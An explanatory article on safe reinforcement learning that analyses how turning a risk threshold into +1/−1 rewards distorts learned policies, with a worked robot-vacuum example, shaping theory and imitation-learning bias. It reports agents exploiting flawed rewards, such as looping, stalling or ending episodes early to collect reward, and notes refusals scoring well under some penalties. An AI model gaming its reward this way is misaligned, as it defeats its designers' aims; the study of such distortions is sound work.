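# Turning a Risk Threshold into Rewards: Sign-Based Reward Shaping in Safe Reinforcement Learning and the Policies It Distorts

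## What a threshold rule for risk is, and what counts as bias

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that can do damage, either while they learn or afterwards. Designers often measure danger with a single number and set a limit on it. The agent then gets a positive reward while the number stays at or below the limit, and a negative reward when it goes above. This rule is appealing because people already think about safety in terms of limits, such as speed limits and dose limits, and because it takes one line of code. Its effect on behaviour is less obvious, because the agent learns to collect reward, and staying within the limit is only one way to do that.

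### The basic terms

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works on an upper floor with an open staircase. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, which includes its position, speed, battery charge and which tiles are still dirty. It picks an *action*, such as driving one tile north. The action takes it to a new state, partly by chance because its wheels can slip, and brings a *reward*, such as +1 for cleaning a dirty tile and 0 otherwise. This is the *task reward*, the reward for the job itself before anyone adds a term for safety. One cleaning run is an *episode*, which ends when the robot docks, runs out of battery or falls down the stairs.

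The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) per step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans a dirty tile on the first step, none on the second and another on the third has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

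In this set-up, a fall down the stairs ends the episode, so the robot loses the tiles it would have cleaned afterwards. That loss is its only incentive to avoid the stairs.

### One number for risk

To give it a better reason, the designer needs a *risk measure*, ρ (rho), which is a number, here between 0 and 1, for how dangerous a state or action is.

The most literal measure of risk is a probability. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) define risk as the probability that the agent ends up in an "error state". A probability needs no rescaling, but it depends on the policy. The tile beside the stairs is riskier for a robot that drives fast, so the tile's risk changes as the robot learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) uses a classifier to estimate a similar probability, that of reaching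 an unsafe state from a given state and action.

The variance of the return, an older measure of risk, can be low when the risk is high. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) gives the example of a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin, where the risk is the chance of going bankrupt within the next k bets. When the gambler is nearly broke, the risk is high but the variance is low, because the game will soon be over. When the gambler has more than k dollars, the risk is zero but the variance is at its largest.

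When failures are too rare to count, risk can be measured by distance instead of probability. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) computes collision risk from how close two ships will pass and how soon, with a second component for their current distance. A value of 0 means no risk and 1 means a collision. Medicine has ready-made risk indices, such as one for blood glucose that rises as a patient's glucose moves away from the healthy range in either direction.

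Many such scores do not come on a scale from 0 to 1. They can be rescaled by dividing by the largest value considered, but a limit stated as a fraction of that maximum means little unless the reader knows which event sets it. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) scores encounters between a mobile robot and a person, with the learner acting as a tester that earns reward for provoking danger. A collision scores between 100 and 200, depending on the two speeds, and a near miss at distance d scores e^(−d), which never exceeds 1. After division by 200, the closest possible near miss scores 0.005 and every collision scores at least 0.5. A limit anywhere between those two values allows every near miss.

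### Four ways to turn the number into a reward

That fraction is α (alpha), the risk limit. The designer chooses a safety term that depends on ρ and usually on α, multiplies it by a weight w, and adds it to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + w × safety term

Four safety terms matter here. The table shows what each one gives for four levels of risk when α = 0.3.

| Safety term | Formula | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.29 | ρ = 0.31 | ρ = 0.90 |
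|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign rule | +1 if ρ ≤ α, −1 if ρ > α | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Signed margin | α − ρ | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Hinge penalty | −max(0, ρ − α) | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Linear penalty | −ρ | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.90 |

The *sign rule* depends only on which side of the limit the risk lies. Raising the risk from 0.29 to 0.31 crosses the limit and lowers the reward by 2, but raising it further to 0.90 has no effect. The rule can be written as 1 − 2V, where V is 1 on a step that violates the limit and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore receives +1 on every step and a penalty of 2 for each violation. If all episodes have the same length, the +1 rewards have the same total under every policy, so only the penalties distinguish one policy from another. If the agent can influence episode length, the +1 rewards matter too.

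The *signed margin*, α − ρ, preserves both the side of the limit the risk is on and its distance from the limit. It equals the linear penalty plus a constant α on every step, so in episodes of fixed length, changing α doesn't change which policy is best. In that setting, a designer who switches from the sign rule to the signed margin to recover information about severity loses the threshold's effect on the policy.

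The *hinge penalty* does have a real threshold. The agent gains nothing by being safer once it is below the threshold, and the penalty grows with the excess above it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based UAV Pathfinding for Obstacle Avoidance in Stochastic Environment* (2023) uses a penalty of this kind for drones. It applies only inside a threat zone around each neighbour, and there is a separate constant penalty for a collision. Di Castro and his co-authors square the excess, which penalises small violations very little and large ones heavily.

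The *linear penalty* keeps the full risk value but drops the limit. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), on ships that must obey the international rules against collisions at sea, multiplies a 0-to-1 collision index for each nearby vessel by a scaling factor and subtracts the result from the reward. The agent is therefore penalized for any risk, including risk the designer would accept. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, avoids a linear penalty partly for a similar reason. Under a linear penalty, useful answers with some risk can score below zero, and an uninformative answer or a stock refusal can then score better. *SafeCap* instead multiplies usefulness by a factor that shrinks as risk rises, so the score never goes negative.

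Some methods discard severity deliberately. *SteinGate* (2026) clips an episode's total cost at its limit, on the grounds that exceeding the limit matters more than the size of the excess. That suits the staircase, where a robot that goes over the edge is broken however far it went, but it suits glucose much less well, since a slightly low reading and a coma are different outcomes. Clipping still preserves differences in cost below the limit, whereas the sign rule erases those too.

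The sign rule is best regarded as a design pattern, since it has no founding paper that everyone cites and published rewards tend to resemble it without matching it exactly. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of language models that use tools, includes a comparison method that combines a second model's verdict on each response, +1 or −1, with a reward for completing the task. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), on chatbots for emotional support, gives a positive reward for a safe strategy in a high-risk state and a penalty for anything else, and the two can differ in size. The sign depends on the second model's verdict in the first paper and on a list of safe strategies in the second, rather than on a threshold set as a fraction of maximum risk.

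*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) gives the closest thing to a general formula, although it trains language models to state their confidence in their answers and does not deal with physical danger. To reward a correct answer, it subtracts the threshold from the confidence, raises the size of the difference to a power p, and keeps the difference's original sign. For a wrong answer, the sign flips. Setting p = 0 would give the two-valued sign rule, and p = 1 would give the signed margin. With p = 2, a correct answer whose confidence is 0.2 above the threshold earns only 0.04.

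### What alpha does, and its two extremes

The *strictness* of the sign rule is the share of states and actions that it marks as negative, meaning those with ρ > α. Strictness rises as α falls, but how fast depends on how the risk values are distributed. Suppose nine-tenths of the vacuum cleaner's possible moves carry a risk below 0.05, because most of the floor is far from the stairs. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.1 then changes the label on at most a tenth of the moves, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 could change most of them.

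With α near 0, almost every step gets a negative reward. A score like e^(−d) never quite reaches 0, so α = 0 would mark every tile in the house as a violation. With α near 1, almost every step gets a positive reward, and at α = 1 none can be negative because no risk exceeds 1. In both cases, the safety term no longer distinguishes between actions. The robot at the top of the stairs gets the same reward, −1 or +1, whether it backs away or drives on. The term still affects episode length, because a constant penalty per step encourages ending the episode early (*termination bias*) and a constant bonus encourages prolonging it (*survival bias*).

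A moderate α can also fail to distinguish between actions in some states, because the rule separates two actions only if α falls between their risks. If the robot is in a state where its actions carry risks of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9, and α is 0.3, all three earn −1. The robot can still learn to prefer the least risky action, but only from what happens on later steps.

Looking at data before choosing the limit is a sensible precaution. *SEVI* (2026), on robots that learn in the real world, calibrates its thresholds on 50 successful and 50 failed runs, picking values that separate safe from unsafe actions and avoiding settings under which nearly all actions pass or nearly all fail. Moving the thresholds by 20 percent changed success rates by less than 9 percent on all three tasks. The calibration step would carry over to reward shaping, but the tolerance to error may not, because SEVI's thresholds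 decide whether an action may go ahead and are not part of a reward.

The letter α causes some confusion, since another well-known α in this field also has to do with caution. *Conditional value at risk* is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.05, one runs the robot a hundred times and averages the five worst runs. That α is a share of episodes. The α of the sign rule is a height on the risk scale, so 0.05 means that any step with a risk above 5 per cent of the maximum earns −1. Lowering either one makes the agent more cautious, as a rule, which makes the mix-up easy to miss. (A third α, the learning rate, sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates. It has nothing to do with risk.)

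### Policy bias and the shaping theorem

*Policy bias* is the gap between two policies: the one that is best under the reward the agent actually receives, and the one that is best for the designer's stated aim. If J is the designer's own yardstick, one can measure the gap as

J(best policy for the aim) − J(best policy under the shaped reward)

For the vacuum cleaner, the aim might be to clean as many tiles as possible while falling in fewer than one run in a thousand. Policy bias is separate from slow or incomplete learning, because an agent that learns perfectly from a distorted reward still arrives at the distorted policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that extra rewards may speed up learning, and so look like a success, while lowering the best performance the agent can ever reach.

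Adding extra rewards to guide an agent goes by the name of *reward shaping*, and the central result about it is more than a quarter of a century old. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer is to assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the agent for a move from s to s′ the discounted difference

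F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so these terms cancel. If the final state has potential 0, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. The shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. By the theorem's converse, any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

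Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use a bicycle example to show what goes wrong otherwise. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. This happened in practice when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards the goal and did not punish it for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

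The sign rule generally fails the same test. Without discounting, potential differences around any closed loop add up to zero, but the vacuum cleaner gets +10 for each lap of ten safe tiles. The rule also fails with discounting. If γ = 0.9, a safe tile needs a potential of −10 for a vacuum cleaner parked on it to get +1 per step, and a risky tile needs a potential of +10 for one parked there to get −1 per step. Driving from the safe tile to the risky one would then have to give a reward of 0.9 × 10 + 10 = 19, but the sign rule never gives more than 1, so no choice of potentials can reproduce it.

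A safety term is supposed to change the policy, so the sign rule is not wrong merely because it can do so. If the task reward alone teaches the robot to go too close to the stairs, adding a potential-based term will only make it learn that behavior faster. (In the literature, "safe" shaping means shaping that provably does not harm learning.) The theorem does mean that a designer who adds the sign rule has no general guarantee about which policy will be optimal, so someone has to check that policy against the stated aim in each case.

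### The limit as a constraint

The formal alternative is to keep the limit out of the reward. In a *constrained MDP*, each step produces a reward and, separately, a cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the cost within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the literature into seven versions of this problem. The most popular version bounds the expected total cost over an episode. Others bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under the limit at every step with certainty. Most people who set a threshold on ρ probably have this last version in mind.

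Unlike a constraint, the sign rule rewards the robot for time spent below the limit and allows enough task reward to outweigh a violation. Each step beyond the limit lowers the robot's reward by 2w compared with a step below it, so the robot will cross the limit to clean a dirty tile if the tile is worth more than the reward it loses.

Lagrangian relaxation is a standard way to connect the two approaches. It moves the constraint into the reward as a penalty with an adjustable weight. *Contrastive Risk Prediction* derives its linear penalty this way. In these terms, the sign rule penalizes the expected number of violating steps, with the weight fixed at 2w. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation, so reducing it limits the probability. But it is a crude proxy, because one ten-step excursion counts as much as ten separate one-step excursions.

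Geibel and Wysotzki were early to build the problem around a user's risk threshold, following Geibel's 2001 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. They considered giving error states a large negative reward instead, and saw two faults in this. The agent generally avoids those states, but nobody knows how large the remaining risk is. This approach also measures harm on the same scale as the return. In a chemical plant the return stands for the yield, and they thought it inappropriate to measure an explosion that endangers lives on that scale.

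Their algorithm keeps separate estimates of value and risk, and ranks actions by ξ × value − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the least risk, and raises ξ step by step until the risk of some state passes the user's limit. They tried it on a grid of 36 squares with 11 error squares along two edges and two goals worth 1 each. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 21 per cent of the time, and the limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the least risk had an average value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk reached 0.46, but it left two additional squares above the limit. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between the two that left only the error squares above the limit.

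Geibel and Wysotzki also show that, when risk and reward share the same discount factor, their weighting is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, or about 1.56 for ξ = 0.64. So their method also produces a penalty, but the user sets the acceptable risk and the search finds the penalty to match. A designer who sets the penalty to −1 directly finds out the risk afterwards.

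## A worked example: how the threshold changes the best policy

The effect of α is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. The one below is fictional, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

After cleaning, the robot vacuum cleaner has to reach its charging dock on the far side of the open staircase. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and rewards are not discounted. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Before setting off, the robot can wait at its starting point for any number of steps. Each step of waiting carries a risk of 0.1, because people walking past could knock it. Three routes lead to the dock.

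| Route | Risk at each step | Total risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: along the edge of the stairs | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B: the long way round | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| C: clear floor, then a squeeze across the top step | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

These risks are scores, not probabilities, so a robot that takes route C still reaches the dock, even though one step has the highest possible risk. Route B has both the lowest total and the lowest peak, so it is the best route whichever of the two the designer cares about. If the total matters, the robot should also leave immediately, because each step of waiting adds 0.1.

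Calculating the returns of a few hand-picked paths takes little work and can reveal a bad reward before any training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* did this for nine published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip with the crash a higher return than staying parked.

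### The best policy at each limit

Suppose the designer adds the sign rule to the docking reward, with a weight of 1. At α = 0.3, each step of waiting gives +1. Each step of route B gives −1, because 0.32 is just over the limit. Route C gives +1 on three steps and −1 on one. A robot that waits 16 steps and then takes C collects 16 + 3 − 1 + 5 = 23. The table gives the highest return for each route, with waiting first wherever it raises the return.

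| α | Route A | Route B | Route C | Never leaving | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −20 | A or C at once |
| 0.2 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 20 | Never leave |
| 0.3 | 17 | 15 | 23 | 20 | Wait, then C |
| 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 20 | Wait, then B |
| 0.7 | 25 | 25 | 23 | 20 | Wait, then A or B |

In an exercise from aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, which accompanies a standard AI textbook, students find every value of a per-step reward at which the best policy changes. In our example, the best policy can change only when α passes one of the risks that occur in the problem, which are 0.1, 0.25, 0.32, 0.6 and 1. Raising α from 0.31 to 0.32 replaces route C with route B, but raising it further to 0.59 has no effect.

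At α = 0.05 every step, including waiting, carries a penalty of 1, so the total penalty depends only on the episode's length, and the robot does best by finishing as soon as possible. Route B is the safest of the three, but the robot rejects it because it is one step longer than the others.

From α = 0.1 upwards, the robot receives +1 for each step it waits. It therefore stays at its starting point until it has just enough steps left to reach the dock, except at α = 0.2, where it never leaves. Leaving by A or C would replace four steps at +1 with four steps at −1, a loss of 8, and the reward for reaching the dock is only 5. Waiting also adds risk. At α = 0.5 the robot takes route B, but 15 steps of waiting raise its total risk from 1.6 to 3.1, which is more than the risk of driving straight along the edge of the stairs.

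University of Waterloo's *Lecture 14 Markov Decision Process* shows both rushing and waiting in a similar grid. The grid is small and has two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1, with the same reward for every step in between. If that reward is below −1.6284, the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. If it is above 0, the best policy avoids both exits. A designer who picks the per-step reward directly can see its sign, but with a risk threshold the sign of a typical step's reward depends on both α and the risk scores, so it is easy to choose α without noticing that sign.

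A loose limit can give routes with different risks the same return. At α = 0.7, every step of A and B earns +1, so the two routes tie even though A carries nearly twice the risk at each step. Chance during training would decide which one the robot takes. At α = 1, all three routes return 25.

### Why a tighter limit leads to a worse route

Suppose the designer starts with α = 0.5, grows worried about the stairs and tightens the limit to 0.3. The robot then switches from B, the safest route by either measure, to C, the route with the highest peak risk. Tightening the limit changes the reward for five steps of B from +1 to −1, which cuts its return from 25 to 15. Route C has no step with a risk between 0.3 and 0.5, so its return stays at 23. The sign rule gives every violation the same −1, even though B's five violations are each 0.02 over the limit and C's single violation is 0.7 over.

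Changing the dock reward or the weight on the safety term doesn't help. A larger reward for reaching the dock raises the return of every route equally. With a weight of w on the safety term, C has a return of 18w + 5 and B has a return of 10w + 5, so C has the higher return at any positive weight, and punishing risk more heavily by raising w widens the gap.

If 0.3 were a hard limit on every step, no route would qualify, and the designer would discover that the limit rules out the job. Under the sign rule, the robot still reaches its dock, with a respectable return of 23.

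Tightening the threshold isn't always harmful in this example, since going from 0.7 to 0.5 breaks the tie between A and B in favour of B. A threshold can also work much better when it limits something other than the score of a single step. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), for example, caps the probability of failure. In one of its tasks, an agent with noisy movements can pass between two pits of lava or take the long way round. With the cap at 0.2 the agent went between the pits, and with the cap at 0.05 it went round, consistently over several trials. With this kind of cap, a long route doesn't lose merely because it has more steps.

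Counting violations without measuring their size is nevertheless common. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods, uses both kinds of cost. A robot that breaks a speed limit incurs a fixed cost however fast it goes, but the cost of exceeding a height limit grows with the excess. Counting also makes results harder to interpret. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) uses constraint costs of 0 or 1, which don't capture the size of a violation, so its evaluation separately measures how far the plant exceeded its limits, alongside the share of time it did so.

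### The same routes under the other rewards

The other three safety terms all keep some information about severity, and on these routes all of them avoid C.

| Safety term | Route A | Route B | Route C | Never leaving | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign rule, α = 0.3 | 17 | 15 | 23 | 20 | Wait, then C |
| Signed margin, α = 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 7.65 | 4.0 | Wait, then B |
| Hinge penalty, α = 0.3 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0 | B |
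| Hinge penalty, α = 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0 | A or B |
| Linear penalty | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.25 | −2.0 | B at once |

With the signed margin, the robot picks B at every value of α. But at α = 0.3, each step of waiting earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the robot waits 15 steps first. Here α controls only whether waiting earns a positive reward, which it does whenever α is above 0.1.

Under the hinge penalty at 0.3, waiting earns zero reward, so leaving now is no better or worse than leaving later. A little discounting or a small penalty per step would make leaving at once the best policy. At 0.7, the hinge penalty ties A and B, just as the sign rule does. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer meant by the limit. If any risk below 0.7 is acceptable, the robot may as well take either route. If 0.7 was only meant as the point where risk becomes intolerable, the reward fails to capture the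 designer's preference for B.

The hinge also relies on the docking reward to get the robot moving. If the dock were worth less than 0.1, the best policy at α = 0.3 would be to stay put, because even route B incurs 0.1 in penalties. *RLVP* (2026) reports the same problem in training. Agents that learned only from penalties, with no reward for the outcome, finished with zero task success on every random seed, while every configuration without a penalty kept making progress. The paper therefore keeps the outcome reward as the main signal and pairs each penalty with a credit for complying, since a penalty only indicates what to avoid. Training without the credit was slower and less stable. The credit resembles the sign rule's +1, but the paper requires that it go to actions the agent cannot game, a condition the sign rule fails in this example.

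Only the linear penalty produces the policy the designer wanted, which is to take route B at once. But B beats C only narrowly. If B were one step longer, its total risk would be 1.92 against C's 1.75, and the linear penalty would favor C despite its peak in risk. The hinge at 0.3 would still favor B, because a sixth step only 0.02 over the limit would add almost no penalty.

### Limiting the peak

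Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) start from this weakness of totals in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that where one large violation can be catastrophic, a limit on the expected total cost is the wrong constraint, because a path with one disaster can still have a low total if its other costs are small. They limit the highest cost along the path instead. Scoring the three routes by docking reward minus highest risk gives 4.4 for A, 4.68 for B and 4.0 for C, and B scores highest however many steps it takes.

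Peaks are harder to optimise, however. Constrained MDPs usually handle a total cost by subtracting it from the reward with a suitable weight, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that such a weight may not exist for a peak cost. In their counterexample, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Stopping gives a reward of 4, has no cost and ends the episode. Continuing gives a reward of 8, has a cost of 0.5 and returns the agent to the same choice. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.4 on the expected peak cost, the best permitted policy stops with probability 0.2 at each step and has an expected return of about 25.7.

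Suppose the designer multiplies the peak by a weight and subtracts it from the return. At any weight below 152, the best policy is never to stop, which returns 80 and breaks the limit. Above 152, the best policy is to stop immediately, which returns 4. At 152 these two policies tie, and both still beat the policy in between. An adjustable penalty works for expected totals, but here no weight produces the right policy.

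At each update, their own method tries to reduce either the amount by which the peak cost exceeds its limit or a scaled-down measure of lost reward, whichever is larger, instead of using a weighted sum. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, it kept the peak cost under the limit. A standard method that adjusts a penalty weight left the peak above the limit and earned less reward.

Another option is to leave the rewards alone and change how the agent combines them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) modifies the learning rule so that, instead of the sum of the rewards on a path, the agent can maximise the largest, the smallest, the average or another summary. If the rewards are negative risks, maximising the smallest reward minimises peak risk. On a grid of 12 squares with a small, varying penalty for each move, maximising the largest reward made the agent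 ignore penalties along the way, because only the goal counted. Maximising the smallest reward made it avoid the worst squares.

In a simulated moon landing, the smallest-reward agent descended cautiously, while the largest-reward agent fired its engines aggressively and risked crashing. Another agent, which maximized the sum of rewards minus their variance, stayed in the air until the mission ended. Landing brings a large reward or penalty, so the agent kept variance low by not landing. The outcome is much like the vacuum cleaner's at α = 0.2, although the lander's objective had no threshold.

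### What the arithmetic leaves out

These results concern the best policy for a robot that already knows every risk and every return. A real agent has to learn them, and it may not arrive at the best policy. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) points out that two rewards can have the same optimal policy and still lead to drastically different learning, with one agent solving the task and the other stuck in poor behaviour. At α = 0.5, route B returns 25 and route C returns 23, so an agent with noisy rewards and limited training could easily settle on C.

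A robot that learns by exploring could wait more often than the table suggests. If it finds out early that standing still earns 20, it has little to gain from clumsy first attempts at a route, and it may stop trying before it learns that it could earn 25. The example also gives the three routes fixed outcomes, so the robot never slips from a safe tile to a dangerous one.

The example also assumes that the risks are known exactly. Suppose a sensor puts the risk of route B's steps at 0.29 when it is really 0.32. At α = 0.3, that error raises B's return under the sign rule from 15 to 25 and changes the best policy from C to B, while B's hinge return rises only from 4.9 to 5.0. This error happens to help, but an error of the same size in the other direction would do harm if α were 0.33. The routes were chosen to make the reversal visible, so they show that tightening the limit can backfire but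 not how often it does.

### Summed risk against highest risk in a robot study

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* provides evidence from actual training on summed and peak risk. Its learner earns reward for provoking danger and controls a simulated factory worker who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second. The machine under test is a mobile robot that delivers parts, and its controller predicts the worker's path and steers to avoid a collision. In some settings, a laser scanner also stops the robot when something comes within 1.25 or 2 metres. Because the learner seeks danger and neither of the two rewards has a threshold, the results are relevant only to the choice between summing risk and taking its peak.

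The accumulated reward gives the learner the current risk score at every step, while the maximum reward gives it only the episode's highest score, at the last step.

The accumulated reward led to a loop. The worker walked in front of the robot and collected near-miss reward until the scanner stopped the robot. A near miss scores only while the robot is moving, so the worker stepped out of the scanner's field, the robot started again, and the worker walked back in front of it. This could continue until the 30-second episode ended. A collision would have given at least 100 times as much reward as any single near miss, but it would also have ended the episode. The loop is the better policy only if its near-miss rewards add up to more than the collision reward, so in some runs the learner may have found the loop first and never switched to causing a collision.

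Some simulations stalled, so the researchers had to add a rule that ends an episode when the worker lingers in the scanner's field without a collision. The rule reduced the looping but did not eliminate it. They found no looping with the maximum reward, because under that reward a second near miss adds something only if it is closer than the first.

The researchers tested every combination of three starting positions and three scanner settings, using three random seeds for each and up to 20,000 episodes per run. Agents trained with the maximum reward caused more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, and agents trained with the accumulated reward did so in 19. The maximum reward also cut average computing time in every setting, by 19 to 61 per cent, and in the best case from about 50 hours to under 20.

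It did much less to increase the variety of collisions found. The researchers sorted collisions into up to nine types, by features such as direction and speed, because a tester that keeps finding the same flaw is of limited use. Summed over the nine settings, the number of types found was 62 for the maximum reward, 61 for the accumulated reward and 59 for random sampling, out of a possible 78. The researchers caution that they tested only one robot system and don't claim that their findings hold generally.

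A sum can also approximate a maximum. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) looks for inputs that make a software-controlled machine break a requirement at some moment. The reward at each step is e^(−m) − 1, where m is the margin by which the machine meets the requirement. Once the margin is negative, the exponential grows quickly, so a severe violation can dominate the total. The near-miss score in the robot study has the same shape, but it is capped at 1, so a long string of near misses can outweigh a single closer one.

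## Imitation learning: how the sign of the reward lengthens or shortens episodes

The stalling and rushing in the worked example also occur without a risk threshold. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert and is given no reward for the task itself. Researchers found that some agents prolonged episodes and others ended them early, and traced both behaviors to the sign of the reward used in training.

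The usual method is *adversarial imitation learning*. A classifier takes a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. The best-known version is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016.

Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. A classifier that can't tell agent from expert has D = 0.5, which gives +0.69 per step under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. Both formulas rank the actions in a single state the same way. But after an episode ends, the reward is zero, often only because the code stops adding rewards, and zero is the worst possible reward under the first formula and the best under the second.

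### When waiting beats finishing, and quitting beats going on

Suppose every step gives +1, and reaching a goal gives a final reward G and ends the episode. Staying forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Waiting k steps and then taking the goal is worth

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏG = 1/(1 − γ) + γᵏ × (G − 1/(1 − γ))

If G is more than 1/(1 − γ), the last bracket is positive and each step of delay shrinks its contribution, so the agent should go to the goal at once. If G is less, each step of delay raises the return. The threshold is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. When there is a time limit and G is below the threshold, the best policy is to reach the goal at the last possible moment, as the vacuum cleaner did.

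Now suppose every step costs 1. Ending the episode at once is worth 0, and going on for n steps to the goal is worth γⁿG − (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). Ending at once is better when

G < (γ⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, a goal 5 steps away is worth reaching only if its reward G is at least about 5.2. The required value rises to 22.3 at 20 steps and 173 at 100 steps. Without a goal, quitting is always better unless the designer adds a penalty for ending early, as in the blood glucose case below. Both conditions scale with the reward per step, so at ±0.1 the required values of G are a tenth as large.

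### A loop, and a learned reward for the end

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) use a three-state example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* to show the survival bias of the positive formula. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 2 and the goal. The step back never appears in the expert's recordings, so a well-trained classifier gives it a reward near zero, but the agent still collects the reward for the first move twice. The expert's path has the higher return only if the reward for the first move is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for the last one, which is about a fiftieth at γ = 0.99.

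The actual rewards are far from that ratio. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so its D is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The reward for the final move is therefore only about 1.6 times the reward for the first, and the agent gets more reward by looping.

The bias can also help. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with a classifier that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, so every step gave the same positive reward. Without demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than directly copying the expert's actions. The sign rule at α = 1 gives the same kind of reward, so it could still appear successful in a task that mostly requires staying upright.

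The positive formula failed on tasks that call for speed. A simulated robot arm had to touch one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, it learned nothing useful from the positive reward.

The fix was to use a learned reward, instead of zero, for the time after an episode ends. After the last step, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves, and the classifier scores that state like any other. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the classifier learns that being in the absorbing state is expert-like, and the agent receives a reward r for every later step there. Together, these rewards add γr/(1 − γ) to the final step, or 99r at γ = 0.99. Finishing then yields as much reward per step as staying active, so the incentive to loop disappears. (Adding the lump sum directly is mathematically equivalent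 but was much less stable in training.) With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks.

### When an episode can end in failure

An absorbing state is the same however the agent reached it, so Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested tasks that can end in failure as well as success. They begin with a perfect classifier that gives R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent can follow the expert up to the last step before the goal and then alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever. It gives up the R it would get for finishing but collects R on every second step after that. Its discounted return is at least as high as for finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for any γ above about 0.618, and most applications use values close to 1.

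Their remedy is a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. If the perfect classifier gives +R for the expert's action and −R for any other, each wrong action in the loop lowers the return by more than the right action after it raises it. Looping therefore yields a lower return than finishing, whatever the value of γ. Quitting early with a wrong action is also worse, because it brings −R where the expert's action would have brought +R.

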